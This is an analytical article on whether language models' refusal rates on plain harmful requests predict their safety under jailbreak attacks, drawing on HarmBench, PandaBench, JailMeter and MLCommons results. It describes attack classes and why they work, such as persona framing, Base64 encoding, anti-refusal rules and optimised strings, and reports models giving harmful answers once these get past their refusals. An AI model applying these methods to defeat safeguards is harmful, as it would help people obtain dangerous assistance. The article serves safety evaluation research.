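# Does a language model's refusal rate on plain harmful requests predict how much its safety falls under attack?

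## Safety without an attack, safety under attack, and the drop

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do harm. After the main training run, developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests for help with violence, weapons, fraud and the like. Testers then count how often the model helps with harmful requests put in plain words, and how often it helps when they rework the same requests to get past its refusals.

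Models usually score worse on safety under attack than on plain harmful requests. The plain test takes less work because it needs no attacks, so people may use its result to predict safety under attack. Whether that works depends partly on how models behave and partly on arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

### How a refusal test works

A tester needs a list of harmful requests, a model, and a judge, which is a person or a second model that decides whether an answer is harmful. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical run at MLCommons, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks for the AI industry. The testers sent the model 1,200 unaltered requests from an existing safety test that covers twelve kinds of hazard. A language model acting as judge then read each answer beside its request and labelled it violating or non-violating. The baseline unsafe rate is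 the share of plainly stated harmful requests that get a violating answer. The remainder is the baseline safe rate, so a model with a baseline unsafe rate of 1% has a baseline safe rate of 99%.

Researchers define harmful answers differently. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, failed any on-topic answer, however poor its advice. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, fail an answer if it treats the harmful act as acceptable or gives practical help with it, so a model that opens with a refusal and then supplies the instructions still fails. Judges also make mistakes, especially on disguised requests. A test made up only of harmful requests cannot detect over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

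### What an attacker changes

A jailbreak is user input designed to make a model give an answer it would normally refuse. The attacker in most of these tests has no special access. In Wei and colleagues' set-up, for instance, the attacker could send chat messages and read the replies but could not see the model's parameters or change the developer's standing instructions.

In the second half of their run, Goel and colleagues turned each request into several altered versions and sent those to the same model. The judge again saw the original request beside the answer, because it might not otherwise recognize the request in a disguised message. The share of harmful answers to the altered versions is the attacked unsafe rate, which papers often call the attack success rate (ASR). The drop is the attacked unsafe rate minus the baseline unsafe rate, in percentage points, and MLCommons reports it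 as the Resilience Gap. Safe rates give a drop of the same size, since the unsafe rate rises by 19 points when the safe rate falls by 19.

Attacks fall into a few classes. Role-play and template attacks keep the harmful request readable but add a persona, a fictional scene or a set of rules for the answer. Encoding attacks put the request into another form, such as a cipher, a language that rarely appears in safety training, or Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Optimised-text attacks use a program that tries strings of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, and keeps those that raise the probability of a harmful answer. Stylistic rewriting keeps the request in ordinary language but changes how it is phrased, for example as verse or a persuasive plea. In a conversation attack, which testers call multi-turn, the attacker spreads the request over several messages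 and adapts to each reply. Repeated tries require the least ingenuity, because a model's replies usually involve some randomness and an attacker can keep sending the same message, or small variants of it, until one succeeds.

These classes overlap and combine, and each contains many methods. Maple and colleagues' scheme for single-turn attacks alone has four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. A tester therefore has to choose an attack set, meaning the jailbreak methods in the test, their settings and the attempt budget (the number of tries the attacker gets on each request). In February 2026 MLCommons complained that organisations were choosing their attacks informally, so each was in effect running a different test.

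### Three questions about two numbers

People who ask whether ordinary safety scores predict robustness may have any of three things in mind.

Readers may want to know whether the baseline refusal rate predicts the level of safety under attack, which is the main concern for anyone choosing a model for a product that will face hostile users. The natural statistic here is a rank correlation, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two tests agree on the order of the same models.

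Readers may want to know whether a model's baseline safety predicts the size of the drop, which is different from how safe the model is under attack. Or they may want to know whether the drop stays the same when the attacks change. If a model loses five points to one attack set and sixty to another, it has a different drop for each set rather than a single drop.

A model can be safer than another both with and without an attack and still have a larger drop. Suppose Model A is safe on 99% of plain requests and 80% of attacked ones, while Model B is safe on 80% and 70%. Model A's safety falls by 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for Model B.

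| | Safe at baseline | Safe under attack | Drop in points | Unsafe answers multiply by | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 80% | 19 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the number of safe answers per unsafe one. Model A gives 99 safe answers per unsafe one without an attack and 4 under attack, so its log-odds fall from 4.6 to 1.4. On every measure in the table, A has the larger drop but is still the safer model under attack.

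The choice of measure can also change which model appears to lose more safety. If A had fallen only to 90%, its drop would be nine points, smaller than B's ten, but its unsafe answers would have multiplied by ten, compared with one and a half for B. Points are useful for estimating how many more harmful answers a given number of attacks will produce, and multiples for judging how much of the original protection is left. Both measures are valid, but a claim that safer models drop more, or less, is incomplete unless the measure is specified.

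### Why the drop cannot simply be correlated with the baseline

Because each model's drop is calculated from its baseline, correlating the two across, say, twenty models is not a reliable way to settle the second question.

Let s_base be the standard deviation of the models' baseline safe rates, s_att the standard deviation of their safe rates under attack, and r the correlation between the two rates. The drop is the baseline safe rate minus the attacked safe rate. Its covariance with the baseline is therefore the baseline's variance minus the covariance of the two rates, or s_base² − r·s_base·s_att. The variance of the drop is s_base² + s_att² − 2·r·s_base·s_att. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and once a factor of s_base cancels, this remains:

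corr(baseline, drop) = (s_base − r·s_att) / √(s_base² + s_att² − 2·r·s_base·s_att)

If the two rates are uncorrelated (r = 0) and equally spread out, the formula gives a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, between baseline and drop. Even if both rates were independent random numbers, models with higher baselines would tend to show larger drops, and most researchers would consider the correlation strong.

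Medical statisticians know this problem well because they often compare patients before and after treatment. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, call it mathematical coupling. They describe trials of blood-pressure drugs in which the patients with the highest initial pressure improved most. Researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients, but the pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, apply the same formula to recovery after a stroke. Their result is negative, −0.71, because they subtract the baseline from the later score rather than the reverse.

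The sign is no safer than the size. It turns negative once r exceeds s_base/s_att, which can happen only if the attacks spread the models out. Some values of corr(baseline, drop):

| r between the two safe rates | Attacked spread 0.4 times the baseline spread | Equal spreads | Attacked spread 3 times the baseline spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.22 | −0.79 |

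The baseline predicts safety under attack equally well throughout the middle row. Yet one tester would report that models with safer baselines lose much more safety under attack, while another would report that they lose slightly less.

Real data can fall in the left-hand column. Maple and colleagues published unsafe rates for eleven kinds of hazard, pooled over eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run). The arithmetic is the same for hazards as for models. Across the eleven hazards, the standard deviation is 6.25 points at baseline and 2.54 under attack, and the correlation r between the baseline and attacked rates is about 0.50. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.91 between baseline safety and the drop, so the more safely models handle a hazard in plain form, the larger its drop tends to be. Maple and colleagues suggest that the safest hazards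 have the most refusal behaviour for an attack to bypass, and that a hazard with a high baseline unsafe rate has less room to get worse. Both explanations are sensible, but with these two spreads the correlation would have been 0.93 even if the baseline and attacked rates had been unrelated. The 0.91 mostly reflects the fact that the attacks brought the hazards' unsafe rates closer together.

Suppose a straight line with slope b predicts the attacked safe rate from the baseline. A line that predicts the drop from the baseline must then have slope 1 − b. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* makes the equivalent point about patients, that the two regressions describe a single relationship and their slopes always sum to 1. Testing whether the baseline predicts the attacked rate therefore means testing whether b differs from 0, and testing whether it predicts the drop means testing whether b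 differs from 1. The slope b also measures how much of a baseline lead remains under attack. Model A led model B by 19 points before the attacks and by 10 after them, so it kept roughly half of its lead.

Goldsmith and colleagues prefer to report the correlation between the first and second scores and the ratio of their variances, rather than the correlation between the first score and the change. That seems right for model tests too, but Chiolero and colleagues caution that scores can spread out because individuals change by very different amounts, for reasons unrelated to where they started. Attacks are likely to spread out models' scores in this way, since a developer may have trained against one attack and never have heard of another.

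Measurement error also links a model's baseline to its drop, because the same chance error affects both. If a model by chance gives fewer harmful answers on the plain test than it usually would, its baseline looks too good and its drop looks too large. A tester can remove this effect by running the plain test twice with different requests, using one result as the predictor and the other to calculate the drop.

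### When nearly every model refuses nearly everything

Refusal training works well enough that many models now refuse close to 100% of plain harmful requests, so their baseline rates vary too little to predict much. Statisticians call this range restriction. Similarly, a driving examiner who only meets candidates with full marks on the theory test can't tell whether theory marks predict good driving. Failing to find a relationship among these models is therefore not evidence that baseline refusal and safety under attack are unrelated.

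Sampling error can further hide the relationship between baseline and attacked safety. Suppose a group of models has true safe rates that average 98% with a standard deviation of one point, and a tester sends each model 100 requests. Sampling error would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is larger than the true spread between models. A true correlation of 0.8 between baseline and attacked safety would then appear as about 0.46, even if the tester measured safety under attack without any error. Including a couple of models with hardly any refusal training can just as easily inflate the correlation, because they do badly on both tests, but the higher correlation wouldn't help anyone rank the safer models.

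When the baselines are close together, the second question also becomes much less informative. If every model starts at 99%, each model's drop is 99% minus its safe rate under attack, so the models with the largest drops are the ones that are least safe under attack.

*Jailbroken* illustrates this on a small scale. It tested 32 harmful requests, with and without attacks, on two models from early 2023: GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Without an attack, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of the 32 requests (3%) and Claude to none. That difference could easily be due to chance, because a model that truly failed on 5% of such requests would still give no harmful answers to a set of 32 about one time in five.

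The two models were nearly tied without an attack, but under attack the gap between them depended on which attack was used. One popular role-play template got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 75% of the requests and from Claude on none. A combination of several simpler tricks, including an encoding, succeeded on 69% with GPT-4 and on 84% with Claude. When Wei and colleagues counted a request as lost if any one of 28 attacks worked on it, both models failed on every request. Claude's drop was therefore zero, larger than GPT-4's, or about the same, depending on the attack set. Claude had probably been trained against harmful role-play, and it refused even a harmless request inside the role-play templates, so some of its robustness there was over-refusal.

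Test designers can influence how much baseline unsafe rates vary between models by choosing which requests to include. For a second, larger set of 317 requests, Wei and colleagues kept only those that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer. Both models therefore had a baseline unsafe rate of zero by construction, so the set measures the effect of the attacks cleanly but cannot show whether baseline rates predict it. Maple and colleagues instead kept requests that at least two of twelve trial systems had answered unsafely, and among those they favoured the ones that most systems had handled safely. This selection gives the baseline rates some variation, but it also makes them higher than the same models' rates on harmful requests in general.

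### Why refusal might not carry over

A model may refuse a harmful request in plain words but grant it when it is disguised, and arithmetic cannot explain why. Later researchers most often start from the explanation in *Jailbroken*, which proposes two ways refusal training can fail.

Wei and colleagues call one reason safety training fails under attack "competing objectives". A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a message that puts these objectives in conflict. For example, a harmless-looking instruction about the form of an answer can make it hard to refuse without disobeying the instruction. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing attacks with similar instructions that did not discourage refusal. Telling GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable opening produced harmful answers to 22% of the 32 requests, while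 telling it to begin with a greeting produced 6%. Rules against the usual wording of refusals produced 25%, and reversing those rules produced none.

The other failure is mismatched generalization. The main training run covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model learns to handle kinds of text on which it was never trained to refuse. The clearest case is Base64, which GPT-4 had learned to read. In a Base64 attack, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand the requests, so its safety did not fall. It gave harmful answers to 3%, the same as with no attack, and 91% of its answers were unclear. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would not fix either failure and might make mismatched generalization worse.

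They called their account a hypothesis, and they could only test it from outside because both companies kept the models' internals private. It has held up better as a way of sorting attacks than as an explanation. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still divides attacks into these two types. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the account as a prominent hypothesis about causes that researchers do not yet understand well, and tries to refine it by examining which kinds of language each stage of training covered. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a simpler description, a failure of invariance, in which the model's behaviour changes with the surface of a request even though the harmful intent stays the same.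 On that view, the drop measures the size of this failure, and the paper's remedy is to train the model to give the disguised request the same refusal it already gives the plain one.

The more informative later work studies the internal activity of open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in this activity largely governs refusal. Removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues then separated this refusal signal from another that tracks whether a request is harmful at all. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals under three kinds of successful attack, chiefly in two models of seven and eight billion parameters. Under persona framing, the harm signal stayed high while the refusal signal fell. The reverse happened when the attack rewrote the request's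 meaning. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both signals and brought the model's internal state close to its state on an innocent message. In all three cases, some signal of harm returned while the model was already writing its answer, too late to stop it.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found much the same for role-play across three model families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and compared the model's internal states on the two. During role-play, the difference between these states remained strong at the request but faded where the answer begins. When they edited the internal states to reverse the effect of the role-play, refusals returned, which is good evidence that the fading helps cause the harmful answers.

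Persona framing looks much like competing objectives, since the model detects the harm but complies anyway. Attacks that use code look like mismatched generalization. The rewriting attack doesn't fit either category very well, because the refusal signal was active and the model still answered. The two categories from 2023 are therefore probably not enough.

The differences between attacks matter more for prediction than their names do. A plain harmful request raises both signals, so a high baseline safe rate shows that the model refuses when both are high, but not how it behaves when an attack has suppressed either or both. Even attacks of the same class may differ in their effects. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a piece of a role-play frame with little effect on its own could have a large one when combined with other pieces, so two testers who both include "role-play" in their attack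 sets may measure quite different drops on the same model.

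## HarmBench and later tables of attacks against models

Checking whether models rank in the same order of safety under different attacks requires a table with a row for each model, a column for each attack, and a column for the unaltered requests. No large table of this kind existed before 2024. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, and those papers seldom compared the same methods. Nobody had standardised the maximum answer length either, and changing it could shift an attack's success rate by up to 30%.

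### What HarmBench measured

HarmBench appeared in February 2024 with 18 attack methods and 33 models, four of which also take images. Excluding those four, it covers 29 models, 400 written requests, 15 attacks and an unattacked condition called "direct request". Half of the written requests, which HarmBench calls "standard", are short and self-contained. The rest either come with a supporting document or ask for copyrighted text. Every model had the same limit on answer length and generated text without random sampling. The judge, a language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the purpose, agreed with human labels 93% of the time. It counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if it does so badly.

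The models date from 2023 and are now of historical interest. They range from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had manually attacked and retrained over several rounds, to open-weight models with no specific safety training. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini Pro had filters that outsiders could not turn off, so their rows give results for the model and filter combined.

Many of the attacks need access to a model's parameters, and only seven ran on all 29 models. Four of those seven differ enough to make a useful comparison:

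- GCG-Transfer is an optimised-text attack. A program found its strings by working on four open-weight models, two of them Llama 2 and two of them Vicuna, and the testers then used the strings unchanged on everything else.
- In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request, reads the target's reply and tries again.
- TAP-Transfer also uses a second model to rewrite requests, but the rewriting took place against GPT-4, and the other models received the finished results.
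- The human jailbreaks are a fixed set of role-play templates that people had shared online. The score is the share of all attempts that succeeded, so it is lower than the score of an attacker who tries every template and keeps the best.

### Do the same models stay at the top?

Mazeika and colleagues did not report rank correlations, but their results for the 200 standard requests are enough to calculate them. The first column of figures below gives the correlation between the models' order under direct requests and their order under each attack. The second leaves out the seven models that were safest under direct requests.

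| Attack | Rank correlation with direct request, 29 models | Without the seven safest |
|---|---|---|
| Human jailbreaks | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GCG-Transfer | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| PAIR | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| TAP-Transfer | 0.77 | 0.53 |

These correlations are high. The three Llama 2 models and the three Claude models were the six safest under PAIR, TAP-Transfer and the human jailbreaks, and five of them were also the five safest under direct request. They ranked slightly lower under GCG-Transfer, where Llama 2 7B was ninth safest even though the attack's strings had been tuned on it.

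A fairer test of the baseline compares it with how well one attack predicts another. Among the same four attacks, the six pairwise correlations run from 0.75 to 0.89 and average 0.82. The four correlations between direct request and each attack average 0.83. In HarmBench, then, plain requests predicted how models would rank under a particular attack about as well as a different attack did.

The second column shows how much of this depends on a cluster of very safe models. It also understates the difficulty of choosing among good models. The seven safest each had a baseline unsafe rate of 1.5% or less, or at most three harmful answers to 200 requests, and differences that small are mostly chance. Under TAP-Transfer, their unsafe rates ranged from 0% to 67%. Qwen 7B and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo tied at 7% under direct request, but the human jailbreaks worked on Qwen 28% of the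 time and on GPT-4 Turbo 1.5% of the time.

### Main effects and interactions

Statisticians would describe these results with two terms. A main effect of model means that some models are safer than others whatever the attack. An interaction means that a model's safety depends on which attack it meets, beyond what the general strength of the model and of the attack would lead one to expect. Some of HarmBench's rows show one or the other quite clearly (all figures are unsafe rates in per cent, on the standard requests):

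| Model | Direct request | GCG-Transfer | PAIR | TAP-Transfer | Human jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 16.8 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 83.7 | 65.5 | 78.4 | 47.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 78.6 | 70.0 | 88.4 | 83.4 |
| R2D2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 39.0 | 81.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 16.5 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 79.9 | 25.9 |
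| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 35.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 60.3 | 2.7 |

Llama 2 and Vicuna illustrate a main effect of the model. Llama 2 is far safer than Vicuna in every column, so a tester would have found it safer using any of these attacks or no attack at all.

R2D2 shows the clearest interaction between model and attack. Mazeika and colleagues built it from the same base model as Zephyr to test a form of adversarial training. During training, a program kept generating new optimised-text attacks against the model's current state, and the training pushed the model to refuse them. R2D2 became almost immune to optimised text. Its unsafe rate was lower than Zephyr's by 82 points under direct request and 79 under GCG-Transfer, but by only 12.5 under PAIR. Judged by the first two results alone, R2D2 would have ranked with Llama 2 and Claude. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that such training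 may need several different kinds of attack to provide general protection.

Between its June and November 2023 versions, GPT-3.5 Turbo became twice as likely to answer a plain harmful request, yet its unsafe rate under the human jailbreak templates fell from 26% to under 3%. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had trained it to recognise well-known templates, so using one made it more likely to refuse. The November version's unsafe rate was 32 points lower with these templates than on plain requests. This does not make it robust, because an attacker can still ask plainly.

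The table's averages can be used to estimate how much of it is main effect and how much is interaction. Without interaction, each cell would equal the model's average plus the attack's average, minus the average of the whole table. R2D2 averages 32% over the four attacks, GCG-Transfer averages 48% over the models, and the whole table averages 47%, so the expected rate for R2D2 under GCG-Transfer is about 34%. The actual rate was zero. Under TAP-Transfer, R2D2's expected rate is about 46% and its actual rate was 67%.

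Across all 29 models and four attacks, this calculation shows that differences between models account for 76% of the variation (the sum of squared differences from the overall average) and differences between attacks account for 11%. The remaining 13% is interaction between model and attack, plus some chance error and some distortion because rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. R2D2 and GPT-4 Turbo alone account for nearly a third of that remainder. Most models in HarmBench therefore behaved much as their general level of safety would suggest, but a few behaved very differently.

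The results for R2D2 and GPT-4 Turbo have identifiable reasons. R2D2's training used one class of attack. GPT-4 Turbo did badly under TAP-Transfer, whose prompts were developed by attacking GPT-4, so the test was harder for it than for models from other companies. (The older GPT-4 of June 2023 had an attack success rate of 67% on the same test.) A baseline refusal rate doesn't reflect how a model was trained or how an attack was developed.

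A benchmark from 2026 approaches the same matter from the side of the attack. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, present Security Cube, which runs 13 attacks and covers ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of its measures is a concentration index, borrowed from the way economists measure whether a few firms dominate a market. If an attack succeeds at rates α₁ to α_N on N models, the index is:

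Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)²

Across N models, the concentration index equals 1/N when the attack works equally well on every model and 1 when it works on only one. For HarmBench's 29 models, the lowest possible value is 0.034. The index is 0.042 for PAIR and 0.059 for the human jailbreaks, so a small group of weak models accounts for more of the human jailbreaks' success.

The index is useful to an attacker or to someone building a test, but it doesn't separate main effects from interactions. If the same few models were vulnerable to every attack, every attack would have a high index even though there was no interaction. Security Cube also provides little information about the baseline, since none of its seven attack measures is the rate of harmful answers to plain requests.

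### The drop does not follow the baseline in a straight line

The high correlations above are for the level of safety under attack. In HarmBench, the rank correlation between a model's baseline unsafe rate and the size of its drop in safety is close to zero, at 0.20 for GCG-Transfer and −0.16 for PAIR. The two are still related, but the relationship only becomes visible when the models are grouped.

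| Baseline unsafe rate | Models | Average drop, GCG-Transfer | Average drop, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5% | 7 | 8 points | 15 points |
| 7 to 21.5% | 11 | 34 points | 39 points |
| 29.5 to 83% | 11 | 25 points | 14 points |

The models with middling refusal rates on plain requests lost the most safety under attack. Those with the lowest rates had little safety to lose, and some attacks drew fewer harmful answers from them than plain requests did. Zephyr, for example, gave harmful answers to 83% of plain requests and to 70% under PAIR. Safety training largely held in most of the models with the highest refusal rates. R2D2 is again the exception, and without it that group's average drop under PAIR would be 8 points instead of 15. A rank correlation only detects relationships that run in one direction, so it misses a pattern like this one, which rises and then falls.

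A model's drop in safety also varies from one attack to another. GPT-4 Turbo's drop is −5.5 points under the human jailbreaks, 14 under GCG-Transfer, 32 under PAIR and 75 under TAP-Transfer. Llama 2 7B's stays between 0 and 17. The drop is roughly stable only for models that resist every attack or almost none.

### Newer models, with baselines near zero

HarmBench's correlations were strong partly because its baselines ranged from 0% to 83%. Few widely used models since then have been as permissive as Zephyr. *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models released up to early 2025 with 19 attack methods and 100 harmful requests. Its benchmark, PandaBench, counts an answer as a successful attack only if the judge, GPT-4o, gives it the highest mark on a ten-point scale.

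Their grid of models and attacks includes a row for plain requests, where 47 of the 49 models have a rate of 5% or less and 19 of those are at zero. The figures are whole percentages, and each appears to be an average over ten settings, nine of which add some outside defence to the model. The most successful attack scores 24% in the grid and 35% in a separate chart of undefended models. The grid is therefore a poor source for exact drops in safety, but it still shows how models rank.

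Three of the attacks that succeeded most often come from different classes. RandomSearch is an optimised-text attack, AIM is a role-play template and PastTense is a stylistic rewriting. Across the 49 models, the rank correlations are:

| | RandomSearch | AIM | PastTense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| RandomSearch | | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| AIM | | | 0.18 |

Results on the plain requests predict much less here than in HarmBench. That is to be expected when so many models tie at 0%, 1% or 2%, because a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation.

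The weak correlations between attacks are harder to attribute to a narrow range of rates, since rates ran from 1% to 26% under PastTense and from 0% to 51% under RandomSearch. Rates under PastTense correlated more closely with rates on plain requests than with rates under either of the other attacks. This makes some sense, because a request in a different tense is still close to a plain request, whereas a template or an optimised string adds a lot of unrelated text.

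The very best models did stay near the top. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never exceeded 5% under any attack in the grid, and the weakest model overall, Qwen3 1.7B, reached 58% under AIM, 51% under RandomSearch and 25% under PastTense. Between these extremes, models with the same average could have opposite weaknesses:

| Model | Average over the grid | PastTense | RandomSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 15% | 2% |
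| Phi-3.5 MoE | 3% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3% | 18% | 0% |

A tester who used only RandomSearch would advise against Phi-3.5 MoE, and one who used only PastTense would prefer it to the other two models. So in PandaBench, the models at the two ends of the ranking differ consistently across attacks, but the order of those in between also depends heavily on the attack used. Shen and colleagues note that some pairings of attack and model have unexpectedly high success rates, and suggest that specialised weaknesses are the cause.

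### Family, age and size

HarmBench's best-known conclusion is that robustness does not depend on a model's size. Earlier work had suggested that larger models would be harder to break. HarmBench compared sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters within six model families and found no correlation between size and robustness, but large differences between families. The three sizes of Llama 2 had unsafe rates of 17%, 13% and 15% under GCG-Transfer. In the Qwen family, which size did better depended on the attack. The largest model had a lower unsafe rate than the smallest under GCG-Transfer (37% against 48%) but a higher one under the human jailbreaks (42% against 28%).

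HarmBench infers that training data and methods matter far more than size to a model's robustness. For example, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat that it tested are both built on Llama 2, so they differ mainly in the training that followed the main run. Under the PAIR attack, Vicuna's unsafe rate was 66% and Llama 2 Chat's was 8%. But the six model families in HarmBench differ from one another in many ways at once, so the comparison cannot identify which part of the training was responsible.

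In *JailMeter* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues added newer models to the comparison. They ran 11 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions and a baseline of the same questions unaltered. Success rates were generally lower for newer models, most clearly within a family. Huang and colleagues attribute this to better safety training, which would make release date something like a main effect.

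In PandaBench, which covers many more developers, Shen and colleagues found that safety did not consistently improve with release date and varied more among newer models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were less safe than its Qwen2.5 models. At 14 billion parameters, the average rate rose from 6% to 13%. Even within the Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 7% in version 3.1 to 10% in version 3.3.

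JailMeter's trend should also be read with caution because its attacks were already public, and developers of newer models had had more time to train against them. Huang and colleagues prepared the attacks with Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini to save money and keep the comparison fair. A falling success rate for this fixed set could mean that models have become more robust in general, or only that they have learned to resist these attacks, as GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have done in 2023 with the templates used against it. The trend is therefore much stronger evidence about attackers who copy published methods than about those who invent new ones.

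Huang and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones. The small models often failed to follow complex, multi-step attacks and gave confused or irrelevant answers. Larger models could carry out the instructions, so they were more exposed once an attack had got past their refusal. GPT-3.5 Turbo had been protected from Base64 attacks in the same way, because it was unable to follow them.

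JailMeter and HarmBench count different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict HarmBench's. JailMeter's judge requires a complete answer that meets the original request, so a model can pass because it is incapable of giving one. HarmBench's judge counts the attempt, except for copyrighted text, where the model must reproduce the passage. On those requests, the largest models did look worse. With no attack, the three sizes of Qwen, from smallest to largest, reproduced the text in 4%, 10% and 26% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that the smaller models were unable to reproduce it.

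PandaBench also uses a strict judge, and its results for the Qwen2.5 family may show both effects. The average attack success rate rises from 5% for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, to 12% at 7 billion, then falls to 6% at 14 billion and 3% at 72 billion. Plausibly, incompetence protects the smallest models and better refusal protects the largest, which leaves those in the middle most exposed. Shen and colleagues report more generally that larger models of the same generation tend to be safer, but they did not test this explanation for the Qwen2.5 results. An incompetent model also loses its protection once someone finds an attack simple enough for it to follow.

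## The MLCommons paired benchmark in 2025 and 2026

MLCommons built its jailbreak benchmark around the comparison between plain and attacked requests, whereas HarmBench and PandaBench include plain requests as one condition among many. The benchmark's main result is the drop in safety from plain to attacked requests, called the Resilience Gap. In October 2025, MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presented the benchmark as the first industry-standard way to quantify that difference. Version 0.5 came out that month, version 0.7 followed in February 2026 without any test results, and version 1.0 came out in October 2026.

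### How the paired design works

MLCommons calls the plain harmful requests seeds. Testers send each system the same seeds in two rounds, one with the seeds unchanged and one with them altered by attacks. In version 0.5 they applied every attack to every seed, so no attack had an easier set of requests than another. One judge labels the answers from both rounds under the same rules. A difference between the rounds therefore can't come from one having more questions about weapons or a stricter judge, though it can still arise because the judge makes more mistakes on oddly formatted answers than on ordinary ones.

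The testers then turn each unsafe rate into a grade by dividing it by the unsafe rate of a reference system. In version 0.5 the reference was a capable open-weight model small enough to run easily, and in version 1.0 it was the second safest of the smaller systems on plain requests. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the public results page for the text-only test, gives the version 0.5 cut-offs as percentages:

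| Grade | Rule | Unsafe rate in version 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe | 0 to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference's rate | 0.1 to 7.7% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference's rate | 7.7 to 23.1% |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times | 23.1 to 46.3% |
| Poor | Three times or more | 46.3% and above |

These cut-offs imply that the reference system's unsafe rate is about 15.4%. They are the same for both rounds, so a system that gives harmful answers to 5% of plain requests and 30% of attacked ones drops from Very Good to Fair. Because the grades are relative to the reference system, whose unsafe rate is nearly as high, a system can help with one in five plain harmful requests and still be graded Good.

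### Thirty-nine systems in October 2025

Goel and colleagues drew their systems from the top 100 open-weight models on a public ranking based on users' votes. They skipped any model that failed to run and published the results without naming the models. The attacks used templates and encodings in a single message, with no optimised text. Across 39 systems and 1,200 seeds, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a drop of 19.8 points that moved it from the Good band to Fair. The share of harmful answers roughly doubled.

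Every system's safe rate fell, and 35 of the 39 systems dropped in grade, 29 by one grade and six by two. The number of lost grades is weak evidence about whether some systems lost more safety than others, because a uniform drop could have produced much the same count. If every system had lost exactly 19.8 points, all those that started at Very Good or Good would have lost a grade, and so would every Fair system with a baseline unsafe rate above 26.5%.

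The bands also differ in width. Very Good covers less than eight percentage points and Fair covers 23, so a given drop is more likely to lower a model's grade if the model starts at the safe end of the scale.

The three systems that started at Very Good all dropped to a lower grade, because no system scored above Good under attack. The four systems that kept their grade must therefore have started at Good, Fair or Poor. They were not necessarily robust, since all four lost some safety. A system that started at Poor had no lower grade to fall to, and one that started near the top of the Fair band could lose about 23 points and still be graded Fair.

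Five systems fell from Good to Poor under attack, a drop of more than 23 points and clearly more than the average. Their baselines were respectable, with unsafe rates close to the reference system's or at least below one and a half times that rate.

The benchmark also gives some evidence that systems that are safer at baseline are safer under attack. Of the three systems graded Very Good at baseline, two finished at Good, the highest grade any system achieved under attack, and the third finished at Fair. The other 36 systems could finish at Good only by starting there and keeping that grade, and at most four, or one in nine, did. Three systems are too few to prove much, but the direction agrees with HarmBench, where plain refusal predicted the order of models under attack fairly well.

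### One average over very different tactics

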